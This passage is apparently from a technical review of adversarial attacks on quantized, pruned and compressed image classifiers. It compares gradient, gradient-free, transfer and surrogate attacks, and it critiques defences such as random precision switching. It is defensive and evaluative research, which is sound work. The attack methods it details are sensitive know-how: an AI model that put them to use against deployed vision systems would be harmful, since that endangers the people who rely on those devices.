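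SPSA shifts every input value at once, each up or down at random, and compares the model's scores after that shift and after the opposite one. It averages many such comparisons. If an activation depends on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of similar size, it typically moves about 55 times as far as when only one value changes, so it is much more likely to cross a rounding threshold.

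Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared these attacks on small image classifiers. They also ran BIM, which is close to PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for the smallest successful change and works on raw scores. The adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Float-32 | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
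|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| C&W | 3% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 73% |

The fully binary network kept 66% accuracy under BIM but only 16% under SPSA with the same limit on the change to each pixel, so most of its apparent robustness to BIM was due to gradient masking. ZOO failed on the 4-bit network, although BIM, C&W and SPSA all broke it easily. Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failure to the rounded activations, because ZOO worked perfectly when only the weights were rounded.

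They credit C&W's success to the straight-through estimator. That can't be the whole explanation, since BIM also needs usable gradients and worked well at 4 bits. C&W may have done better on the binary network because it uses the network's raw output scores, which avoids the problem that Gupta and Ajanthan found. It also had no fixed limit on the size of its changes, and its successful images on the binary network changed some pixels by much more than BIM was allowed to.

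ZOO's few successful attacks changed the images very little. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO measures the true slope better than C&W does, where it can measure it at all. But ZOO only reduced the 2-bit network's accuracy from 87% to 83%, and its successes may well be the easiest images, including some that the network already misclassified.

Bernhard and colleagues found no gradient masking with 1-bit weights alone, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan found a lot. This is probably because Bernhard's team left the first and last layers in floating point, while Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary. Gupta and Ajanthan also report no masking in binary networks for ImageNet, which usually keep those two layers in floating point. Whether the first and last layers are quantized can therefore matter as much as the bit width.

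Gradient-free search can be weaker than a repaired gradient attack. On a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, Gupta and Ajanthan found that the gradient-free Square attack left 21.45% accuracy, while rescaled PGD left at most 0.04%. The Square attack also needs much more computation.

### Direct attacks on three microcontroller models

In April 2024, Costa and Pinto published tests of three networks small enough for microcontrollers: the CIFAR-10 classifier, a network that detects whether a person is in the picture, and a classifier of coffee plant diseases. They trained each in float-32, then quantized it to 16 and 8 bits, rounding both weights and activations under the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for running networks on these chips. For each attack, they looked for settings that pushed the float-32 model's accuracy below random guessing, though they didn't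 always succeed. They then used the same settings to attack the quantized versions.

Of the gradient-free attacks that they ran directly, ZOO and Square use class scores, while GeoDA and the Boundary attack need only the predicted label. The CIFAR-10 classifier had these adversarial accuracies:

| Direct attack | What the attacker reads | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
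| ZOO | scores | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square, limit on each pixel | scores | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square, limit on total change | scores | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% |
| GeoDA | labels | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Boundary | labels | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

At 8 bits, score-based attacks did badly and label-based attacks did well, even though scores contain more information than labels. The average distortion for ZOO, a score-based attack, was 0.00 in every norm, which means it did not change the inputs.

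One likely reason is that the 8-bit model also rounds its output, so each score can take at most 256 values. When the network is confident, many different inputs produce identical scores, so an attacker who relies on score changes has nothing to guide the search. Label-based attacks are less affected. They start from an image the network already misclassifies, or from a point on the boundary between two classes, so the attacker only needs to know which side of the boundary an input is on.

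The coffee classifier shows the same pattern. Its 8-bit version kept 78.7% accuracy under the pixel-limited Square attack but only 1.0% under the Boundary attack. On the person detector, both label-based attacks failed against every version, including the float-32 one, so quantization did not cause the failure.

The 82.3% for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 29.9% when the attack came from the float-32 original. Both attacks used the same settings and changed each pixel by at most about 0.01 of the brightness range, so the comparison is fair.

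At least 52.4% of the test images must therefore have an altered version that fools the 8-bit model but that the direct attack missed. The 82.3% reflects this failed search and doesn't show that the model is robust. Costa and Pinto agree that this is gradient masking, and the same reversal appears in their other two 8-bit models. At 16 bits, where scores can take far more values, the direct Square attack beats the transferred one.

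To measure the masking, they estimated gradients for the three versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier by making small changes to the input. The share of zero entries was 70.20% for float-32, 72.68% for int-16 and 88.18% for int-8. An attacker on the 8-bit model has nonzero gradient estimates for about 363 of the 3,072 input values, compared with about 915 on the float-32 model.

That fits the failed attacks, but the 70% figure is strange because a floating-point network should respond at least slightly to nearly every pixel. Something other than quantization must cause most of the zeros, perhaps very confident outputs or too small a probe. The increase from 70% to 88% is therefore better evidence of quantization's effect than the 88% itself.

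### Does needing a larger change mean real robustness?

The label-based attacks did fool the int-8 models, but they had to change the images much more. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack's average change, measured as Euclidean distance, was 0.19 for float-32 and 1.38 for int-8. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization moves images further from the boundary between classes. They also cite a geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues in which that distance grows as weights lose precision.

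When an attack finds an adversarial example, a closer one may still exist. The images from the transferred Square attack had an average change of 0.65, less than half the Boundary attack's 1.38, and they fooled the 8-bit classifier on most of the test set. The Boundary attack clearly changed many images more than necessary, so its sevenfold increase in distance is due more to the attack than to the model.

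*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) makes a similar argument using fake-quantized networks, for which an attacker can compute approximate gradients. The C&W attack reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.1% accuracy or less at every bit width from 1 to 16. It changed the images by an average of 0.11 for the full-precision network, 0.16 at 8 bits and 0.82 at 1 bit. The paper treats the need for larger changes as real but limited protection, because they are harder to make and easier to notice.

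They may be right about 1 bit, although C&W could also have struggled to find the closest adversarial example. At 8 bits, the precision that phones and microcontrollers typically use, the increase is only about 40%, and it disappears at 12 and 16 bits.

Other results in the same paper are harder to attribute to rounding. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, the CIFAR-10 network had 11.9% adversarial accuracy at full precision, 13.7% at 1 bit and 36.7% at 16 bits. If rounding were the cause, the 16-bit network should have been the closest to the full-precision one. Each version was trained separately from scratch, so differences in training may explain more of the variation in accuracy than the number of bits does.

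### Is an attack on a copy really a direct attack?

Costa and Pinto consider a direct gradient-based attack on their quantized models impossible because, under TensorFlow Lite Micro's rules, the split between whole-number and fractional bits varies through the network, even between the inputs, outputs and weights of one layer. They also say that attacks based on the straight-through estimator don't apply to such models. They count an attack on a copy converted to float-32 as a transfer attack. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) also calls direct white-box attacks on 8-bit hardware impossible, because the gradient is discontinuous, and instead trains a surrogate using 50,000 queries.

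Costa and Pinto are right that there is no useful exact gradient. The varying formats aren't a real obstacle, because each one amounts to a different scale, a known constant that the attacker can multiply by. For example, a value stored as 42 with a step of 0.01 is 0.42, and one stored as 4 with a step of 0.1 is 0.4. The attacker can add the straight-through estimator to the backward pass, so it doesn't have to be part of the model either. The models that Costa and Pinto tested were built only to run forward, but an attacker who has the weights can write the backward pass.

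Others count such an attack as white-box. *Obfuscated Gradients* uses the term for attacks that approximate only the backward pass, and Bernhard and colleagues use it for attacks on quantized networks with the straight-through estimator. In these attacks, the attacker knows the target completely and tests every candidate image on the target's actual function, and only the direction of each step is approximate.

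This argument depends on the copy computing the same function as the device, and "dequantized copy" can mean two things. If the attacker converts the weights to floating point and leaves the activations unrounded, the copy is a smooth network that the device never runs, and Costa and Pinto are right to call an attack on it a transfer attack. A fake-quantized copy that rounds every activation where the device does is much closer to what the device computes.

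A floating-point simulation of the quantized model can even be exact. The product of two 8-bit signed integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, and a 32-bit float represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so it can add 1,024 such products without error. 64-bit floats can handle much larger layers. The attacker must also reproduce how the device scales each sum back down to 8 bits. A scaling error might shift an activation by one step, which rarely matters for ordinary images but could matter for adversarial ones, because many of them lie just across the boundary between two classes.

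An evaluator can check this by measuring fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the device give the same answer, on a test set that includes attacked images. If the two always agree, every image that fools the copy also fools the device, and the distinction between a white-box and a transfer attack makes no practical difference. If they disagree on a few percent of attacked images, the result is a transfer attack from a very good surrogate. Costa and Pinto released their models and code, so someone could check these networks by running PGD on fake-quantized copies and testing the images on the microcontrollers.

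They did convert their quantized models back to float-32, but only to compare gradient directions with those of the originals. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The coffee models scored 0.99, but the CIFAR-10 and person-detection models scored 0.00 at both 8 and 16 bits.

If that were accurate, the original model would be a useless surrogate for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but one attack computed on it cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 9.8%. The 16-bit result is even less plausible, because rounding to 16 bits moves a number by less than a hundred-thousandth of its range. The zeros probably come from how the gradients were measured.

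### An attack designed for compressed models

PGD with a straight-through estimator is a general attack adapted to quantization, whereas Yu and colleagues presented Spear (IJCAI 2024) as an attack designed for compressed models, whether pruned or quantized. They assume that 32-bit floating point can emulate almost any lower-precision format, so they don't treat the gradient of a quantized network as a special difficulty.

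Spear trains a separate network to alter images so that the compressed model's answers differ from the original's. It therefore needs both models. During training, the original and compressed models stay fixed while the attacking network learns to minimize

$$L = c_1 L_p(I_b) + \frac{c_2}{L_p(I_a)} + c_3 L_d(I_b) + \frac{c_4}{L_d(I_a)} + c_5 L_a$$

Here $I_b$ is the unaltered image and $I_a$ the altered one. $L_p$ measures how far the two models differ in their predicted classes, and $L_d$ how far they differ in all their class probabilities. The loss divides by the differences on altered images, so it falls as the models disagree more on those images. The last term comes from a second network that classifies images as altered or unaltered, and it pushes the attack towards changes that are hard to detect.

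On ResNet-50, a network with 90% of its weights removed kept 69.5% ImageNet accuracy under Spear at a budget of 0.001, and 19.8% at a budget of 0.1. The 8-bit version kept 68.3% and 20.3%. Yu and colleagues also tested two object detectors, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. At a budget of 0.1 the results were:

| Detector | Compression | PGD | Spear |
|---|---|---|---|
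| RetinaNet | 90% of weights removed | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| RetinaNet | 50% removed, 16-bit floats | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| RetinaNet | 8-bit integers | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 90% of weights removed | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | 50% removed, 16-bit floats | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 8-bit integers | 35.6 | 33.1 |

Spear was stronger than PGD every time, but only by about 1 to 3 points. Yu and colleagues report that average precision varied by no more than 0.15 points either way with different random seeds, so the lead isn't chance variation between training runs. The comparison may still overstate Spear's advantage. Yu and colleagues describe the usual practice as computing attacks on the original model and then testing them on the compressed one. If they produced the PGD results this way, some of Spear's lead comes from using the compressed model during the attack.

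PGD also looks weak here. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, which should be enough to ruin an undefended detector. A stronger baseline would be PGD computed on a fake-quantized copy of the 8-bit detector.

Yu and colleagues also tested the attack with one term of the loss removed at a time. On ResNet-50 at the largest budget, removing the term for class probabilities on altered images raised the pruned model's accuracy from 19.8% to 31.2% and the 8-bit model's from 20.3% to 26.3%. Removing either term for unaltered images also weakened the attack by about 2 to 3 points. This is odd because both models are fixed, so those terms shouldn't depend on the attacking network.

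## How well do attacks made on the original model carry over to a quantized one?

An attacker who has the original floating-point model can use its gradients without repairing them, but the altered images then have to fool the quantized network. When Costa and Pinto transferred attacks to their 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, it kept 78.4% accuracy under one attack and 5.6% under another. Much of that gap depends on where each attack stops, and quantization explains less of it than researchers often assume.

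### What rounding does to a small change

Suppose again that a device rounds an activation to the nearest 0.1. Moving the activation from 0.42 to 0.43 leaves the stored value at 0.4, but moving it to 0.46 raises the stored value to 0.5, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.1. Bernhard and colleagues call this quantization shift.

Rounding the weights can also cancel an attack. Suppose a wrong class's score is 0.54 times a pixel value and the right class's score is 0.46 times the same value. Raising the pixel value favours the wrong class in the original model, but if both weights round to 0.5, raising it increases both scores equally.

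Across many activations, the changes that rounding erases and those it enlarges tend to balance out. Suppose an attack moves 1,000 equally important activations by 0.01 each, all in the harmful direction, and their starting values are spread evenly between grid points. About 900 of them don't change after rounding and about 100 change by 0.1, so the total change is still about 10. But the number that change varies by chance, so the total is typically off by about 1 in either direction.

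That variation can defeat an attack that barely succeeds. If the network changes its answer when the total passes 9.9, an attack that stops at 10 will fail almost half the time after rounding. An attack that moves each activation by 0.03 reaches about 30, give or take 1.5, so it still works.

This averaging doesn't happen at the input. A digital photograph consists of whole brightness levels. If the device's 8-bit input format uses the same levels, every pixel starts on a grid point. A change of 0.3 levels then always rounds to 0, and a change of 0.8 always rounds to 1.

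### When the two gradients disagree

The other obstacle is that the original's gradient may point in the wrong direction for the deployed model. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the deployed model's loss $L_D$ rises by about

$$\delta \cdot \nabla_x L_D = \lVert \delta \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_x L_D \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the change and the deployed model's gradient. If the attacker moves along the original's gradient, $\cos\varphi$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. At 1 the transfer attack is as efficient as a direct one, and at 0 it has no effect to a first approximation.

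Bernhard and colleagues found cosines close to 0 between networks of different bit widths, with the lowest values for fully binary networks. Costa and Pinto reported 0.00 for two of their three models, although the last section gave reasons to doubt those zeros.

But a low cosine doesn't rule out transfer. In an image with 3,072 values, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.1 indicates a real relationship. An attack with a cosine of 0.1 has only a tenth of the effect of a direct attack of the same size, but it can still succeed because direct attacks often need only a small part of their budget.

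*Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.118 between a 32-bit ResNet-34 and 16 target networks. Adversarial images made on a 32-bit ResNet-34 still fooled a larger full-precision ResNet-50 76.2% of the time at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

### Networks trained separately at each bit width

Bernhard and colleagues made adversarial images on 1-, 2-, 3-, 4- and 32-bit networks and tested each network's images on all the others. They trained each network separately. The quantized networks round both weights and activations, and this rounding was applied during training. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BIM, a close relative of PGD, with 100 steps and a budget of 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels.

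| Attack made on | Float-32 target | 1-bit target | 2-bit target | 3-bit target | 4-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float-32 | 7% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| 1-bit | 88% | 66% | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 2-bit | 30% | 68% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| 3-bit | 38% | 67% | 35% | 11% | 33% |
| 4-bit | 32% | 69% | 26% | 42% | 6% |

The 1-bit network is a poor surrogate because its gradients are masked. It also resists adversarial images made on the other networks. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 16% when computed on the 1-bit network itself, but only to 64% when computed on the 32-bit network.

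Bernhard and colleagues describe transfer between the other networks as poor. Transferred attacks are clearly weaker than direct ones, but images made on the 32-bit network still reduced the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%, too large a drop for a manufacturer to consider the network safe.

It is also doubtful that rounding causes most of the loss, because transfer did not steadily improve as the grid got finer. When only the weights were quantized, attacks from the 32-bit network left 28% accuracy at 1 bit, 33% at 2, 29% at 3 and 27% at 4. When the activations were also rounded to 4 bits, accuracy was almost the same, at 26%. Separate training is a more likely cause, because two networks trained from different starting points can learn different functions even at the same precision.

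### Attacks that stop too early

Testing that explanation requires several full-precision networks that differ only in their training runs. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They attacked each copy and tested the images on the other nine. To keep differences in ordinary accuracy out of the result, they used only images that both networks classified correctly, and defined transferability as

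$$TM = \frac{f_{st}}{f_{ss}}$$

where $f_{ss}$ is the number of images that fool the source network and $f_{st}$ the number of those that also fool the target. The results for copies trained with stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, were:

| Attack | Images that transferred | Average change (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 89.9% | 1.41 |
| C&W, confidence 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 |
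| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 |
| C&W, confidence 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 |

DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between classes lies, moves the image there, and stops once the network misclassifies it. C&W with a confidence of 0 also looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. With a confidence of 30, C&W must raise a wrong class's raw score 30 points above the right class's, which takes a larger change.

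None of these networks was quantized, yet about 95% of the DeepFool images failed to transfer. If DeepFool images transfer poorly to a quantized network, the cause may therefore be DeepFool's weakness on any second network. PGD images transferred well between the copies, so retraining isn't always a serious obstacle. Transfer also depends on the architecture, since only 58.6% of PGD images transferred between copies of VGG-11, an older design.

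Bernhard and colleagues' results show the same contrast. For their transfer tests, they used a confidence of up to 25 for C&W but 0 for ZOO, its gradient-free version. Both attacks nearly always fooled the 32-bit network when run on it directly. The 4-bit network's accuracy was 32% on the transferred C&W images and 83% on the transferred ZOO images.

Where an attack stops also helps explain why attacks sometimes transfer well in only one direction. Ravikumar and colleagues trained some copies of ResNet-18 with Adam, another training method. Of the high-confidence C&W images made on the first group, 88.3% transferred to the Adam group, but only 14.9% of those made on the Adam group transferred to the first. However, C&W made changes almost four times as large on the first group. Under PGD, which had the same budget on both groups, the rates were 91.6% and 95.3%.

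Ravikumar and colleagues found a stronger asymmetry in networks that round their input images to 1 or 2 bits per colour value. Attacks made on a 2-bit-input network transferred to other networks far more easily than attacks on those networks transferred to it. This is probably because 2 bits allow only four values, roughly 64 brightness levels apart if they cover the full range evenly, so a change of 8 levels doesn't alter most pixels after rounding.

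Ravikumar and colleagues found no general pattern in how well attacks carry over to models with rounded weights and activations, the usual form of quantization. Results varied so much with the dataset and architecture that the researchers declined to recommend a bit width to either attackers or defenders.

### One network, rounded after training

Costa and Pinto quantized their networks after training, so the 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions share one set of trained weights, which makes this a much better test of rounding itself. The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for attacks made on the 32-bit version. The second column is the average change to each altered colour value, calculated from the total change and the number of values altered.

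| Attack | Average change, in brightness levels | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| C&W, Euclidean | 0.25 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Boundary | 0.68 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 3.9 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Square, limit on each pixel | 2.8 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| C&W, largest single change | 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

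AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD, was almost as effective against the quantized model as against the original. DeepFool lost most of its effect.

Rounding to 16 bits barely changes the network, so the only adversarial images that should stop fooling it are those almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. GeoDA and the Boundary attack both search along that boundary and finish close to it. Their images usually failed on the 16-bit network, even though GeoDA had changed the average value by almost four levels. The size of the change didn't help because the images still ended so close to the boundary.

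At 8 bits, converting the altered images to integers probably weakens the attacks further. DeepFool and Euclidean C&W changed the average colour value by only about a quarter of a brightness level, so the conversion may have erased most of the attack before it reached the network's first layer.

AutoAttack changed nearly every input value by about 0.8 brightness levels. If the input format allows only whole levels, rounding increased this to 1, so the 8-bit network received a slightly larger change than the attack had computed.

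The C&W version that limits the largest change to any one pixel is an exception. It also looks for a small change, but it transferred very well. It moved the images about three times as far in total as the Euclidean version did, which presumably took them well past the boundary.

Costa and Pinto also ran PGD at a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10 and the coffee images, accuracy fell smoothly for the 32-bit and 16-bit networks, and their curves overlapped. The 8-bit network's accuracy dropped only when the budget passed certain thresholds. Input rounding would produce this pattern, since PGD changes most pixels by the same amount and they would all cross to the next level together.

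The same contrast between attacks appears on the other two networks. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 2.2% on the 8-bit person detector and 9.5% on the 8-bit coffee classifier, while DeepFool reduced it to only 69.9% and 40.6%.

Costa and Pinto attribute poor transfer to both quantization shift and gradient misalignment. But misalignment doesn't explain DeepFool's result on the coffee classifier, where the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

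### Does quantization make the network safer overall?

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that ordinary quantization made networks less robust to adversarial attacks, including black-box attacks, so rounding does more than erase perturbations. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, even the best ordinary quantized network was 9.1 points less robust than the full-precision network, and using fewer bits widened the gap.

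This attack uses its whole budget, so rounding is less likely to remove its changes. The changes can also grow from layer to layer until rounding enlarges them. The paper proposes a training method that keeps them small enough for rounding to remove. Networks trained this way were more robust than their full-precision counterparts, and the advantage was largest at low bit widths.

Another approach avoids the weaknesses of particular attacks by using SMT solvers, which can prove that no input in a given region changes a network's answer. Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues used such proofs in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) to check how much of a network's robustness survives quantization, and reported figures of 98.6% to 99.7% relative to the full-precision networks. In their transfer tests, attack success fell to as low as 52.05% as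 the perturbations became subtler.

Quantization left the networks' robustness almost unchanged, and the attacks that transferred worst were the ones with the least margin. Together, these findings suggest that when an attack fails to transfer, often that particular image no longer fools the quantized network but a nearby one still does.

A proof about the original model still might not hold for the deployed one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found that analysing a real-valued network often leads to false conclusions about its quantized versions, both in claiming robustness and in detecting attacks. Even at 99.7%, some guarantees fail, and an attacker can search for those cases.

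### Making the surrogate more like the target

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can't rebuild the deployed model, because both its bit width and its architecture are unknown. They first compared plain 32-bit and 2-bit surrogates on ImageNet, using MIM, an iterative attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, with a budget of 16/255. The attack success rates against ResNet-18 were:

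| Surrogate | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 95.3% |

Attacks made on the original 32-bit network carry over to its 8-bit version at a rate of 99.0%. This may be the most useful number in the table for a manufacturer, since 8 bits is the usual precision on phones and microcontrollers. However, the attacks used a large perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in other studies.

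Adversarial images made on the 32-bit ResNet-18 work best against the 32-bit and 8-bit targets, while those made on the 2-bit version work best against targets at 5 bits and below. Going from 8 to 5 bits matters more than going from 5 to 2. Yang and colleagues quantized the networks during training, and the split may have arisen because this training changed the low-bit networks much more than the 8-bit one.

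If the surrogate's architecture differs from the target's, a 2-bit surrogate can work better than a 32-bit one. Attacks made on the 2-bit ResNet-34 were more effective against every version of ResNet-18 than attacks made on the 32-bit ResNet-34. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ResNet-34 as the target, the 2-bit surrogate was slightly worse than the 32-bit one against 32-bit and 8-bit targets and better against the rest.

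Quantization Aware Attack tries to combine the advantages of both surrogates. It trains one surrogate, with weights $w$ and quantization settings $\beta$, to classify images correctly at both precisions:

$$\min_{w,\beta} \sum_i \left[L\left(f_{32}(x_i, w), y_i\right) + L\left(f_2(x_i, w, \beta), y_i\right)\right]$$

In practice, switching the weights between precisions disrupts batch normalization, a step that rescales activations using their running averages. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the weights at 2 bits and switch only the activations:

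1. Start from a 2-bit network that someone has already trained.
2. Fine-tune it for one pass through the training data, alternating between 2-bit and full-precision activations from batch to batch.
3. Run an ordinary iterative attack on it, again switching the activations at every step.

An image made this way can't depend on the details of one rounding grid, because only half the steps use that grid. A simpler version skips the fine-tuning and alternates between a network and its post-training quantized copy. Anyone with the original model and standard quantization software could do this, but it is less effective.

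With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the method raised MIM's average success rate against nine quantized networks from 81.9% to 93.7%. The targets were versions of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 at 2 to 8 bits. Against the 8-bit MobileNet-v2, success rose from 75.5% to 93.2%. CIM, which also varies the image during the attack, already transferred well and gained less, rising from 94.1% to 97.7%.

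The improvement was larger on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. PGD's average success rate against quantized targets rose from 42.5% with an ordinary ResNet-56 as the surrogate to 81.4% with the modified one.

These figures can be used to compare surrogates but not bit widths, because Yang and colleagues' success rates may include images that a low-bit target misclassified even before the attack.

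The reason the method works is less clear. Yang and colleagues credit better-aligned gradients, but the average cosine similarity only rose from 0.118 to 0.125. They also found that loss changes less abruptly around images made on the quantized surrogates, so these images should still work despite small differences between networks. On ResNet-34, however, the loss was about as smooth for the plain 2-bit surrogate as for the modified one, so smoothness probably doesn't explain the modified surrogate's extra success. Switching grids during the attack may matter more.

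### Defences that change precision at random

If attacks transfer poorly between precisions, changing a network's precision unpredictably could protect it. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) describes such a defence, Random Precision Switch, for hardware that can run a network at several bit widths. For each inference, the device quantizes the weights and activations to a precision chosen at random from a set.

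The network needs special training to stay accurate at every precision. The procedure picks a precision at random, creates attacked images with seven steps of PGD, and trains the network on them. It also keeps separate normalization statistics for each precision, which makes attacks transfer less well between precisions.

According to the paper, the defence works as long as the attacker generates the attack at a different precision from the device's. The assumed attacker may know the weights but has to guess the precision, and prepares each image for one guessed precision.

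The random choice of precision is the part of a quantized network most like a cryptographic key, because the device can change it for every input. But with five precisions, there are only five possible keys. An image that fools the network at just one precision works on one attempt in five on average, so an attacker who can show it to a camera five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

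An attacker who knows about the defence can also avoid guessing by looking for one image that works at all $k$ precisions:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q} L\left(f_q(x'), y\right)$$

Here $f_q$ is the network at precision $q$. An attacker with the full-precision weights and the normalization statistics can make every version by rounding, then add up the versions' gradients at each PGD step. In ResNet-18 networks without adversarial training, adversarial images made on the 2-bit version fooled every other version at least 91.8% of the time, so a single set of images can work across precisions. This doesn't show that the defence would fail, because these networks were undefended, but a convincing test of the defence has to include an attacker who targets all the precisions together.

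Adding up gradients has a weakness that Ravikumar and colleagues identified in attacks on ensembles, groups of networks that vote on the answer. One network's gradient can be so large that it drowns out the others. If three networks have slopes of 10, −1 and −1 for a pixel, the average is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel even though two of the three call for lowering it. Their solution is to average only the signs:

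$$D = \text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sign}(G_i)\right)$$

where $G_i$ is the gradient of network $i$. In the example this gives −1, and the attacker lowers the pixel. The change made attacks up to 1.56 times as successful with no extra computation. Tests of a random-precision defence could use the same trick.

Bernhard and colleagues tried a related defence that runs every input through a 32-bit network and its 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions. On CIFAR-10, it outputs a prediction only if at least four of the five networks agree. It did so for 87% of unaltered test images, and 90% of those predictions were correct.

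When BIM used only the 32-bit network to compute the attack, the group of five networks rejected or correctly classified 44% of the attacked images, while the 4-bit network on its own classified 26% correctly. This improvement requires the device to run all five networks and refuse to answer on about one ordinary image in eight.

Bernhard and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture but not how the device implements it, and who therefore transfers attacks from the full-precision model. They acknowledge that the defence is useless against someone who knows the implementation.

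Ravikumar and colleagues tested their ensembles with attacks aimed at all the members together. At a small attack budget of 0.01, an ensemble of a full-precision ResNet-18 and two others, one rounding its input to 1 bit and the other to 2 bits, was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network alone. It was only 1.30 times as robust as the 1-bit-input network alone, so most of the protection came from the coarse input rather than from mixing precisions.

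## How well do such attacks carry over to pruned and distilled models?

Rounding changes every weight slightly, whereas pruning removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged until retraining. The removed weights are usually the ones an attack depended on least, so a pruned network tends to keep the original network's weaknesses.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, ten with weights of size 0.5 and 90 with weights of size 0.02. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $6.8\epsilon$. Pruning the 90 small weights removes 90% of the parameters, but the same change to the inputs still shifts the score by $5\epsilon$, or 74% as much.

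Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, found something similar in a full-sized network. They made targeted adversarial images on ResNet-50 and scored how much each attack depended on each parameter $\theta_i$:

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_i) = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2} \times \theta_i^2$$

The score includes the square of the parameter's size, so small weights tend to score low. Removing the lowest-scoring 0.5% of parameters left the success rate at 98% or more for all eight attack methods tested, while removing the highest-scoring 0.5% cut it to between 16.0% and 64.5%. Some of that drop probably comes from damage to the network, since a targeted attack fails if the network gives any answer other than the one the attacker chose.

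Pruning usually removes far more than 0.5% of the weights. Once the small weights are gone, further pruning removes weights that the network needs, and retraining has to build new features from the remaining ones. An attack aimed at the old features may then fail.

### Pruning from slight to extreme

Zhao and colleagues looked for that point in October 2018, using two small image classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 parameters and classifies MNIST's handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy. CifarNet has 1.3 million parameters and reaches 85.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They pruned individual weights with a method that lets a deleted weight return if it grows again, and retrained for at least 300 passes through the data.

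They ran three iterative attacks: DeepFool, a repeated fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), and a version of I-FGSM whose steps are proportional to the gradient (I-FGM). They ran each attack directly on the compressed networks, and also transferred adversarial examples from each compressed network to its original and from the original to the compressed network.

At moderate sparsity, attacks transferred from the original network to pruned networks and from pruned networks to the original. Attacks from the original worked slightly less well on pruned networks, and least well at the sparsity where a network has just stopped overfitting but hasn't yet lost accuracy. With more pruning, accuracy under attack fell quickly, along with ordinary accuracy.

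Adversarial images from extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the original, unpruned network, but those sparse networks had often lost too much accuracy to be worth deploying. The paper's conclusion states that attacks from heavily pruned models work well against the original, which contradicts its own results and summaries.

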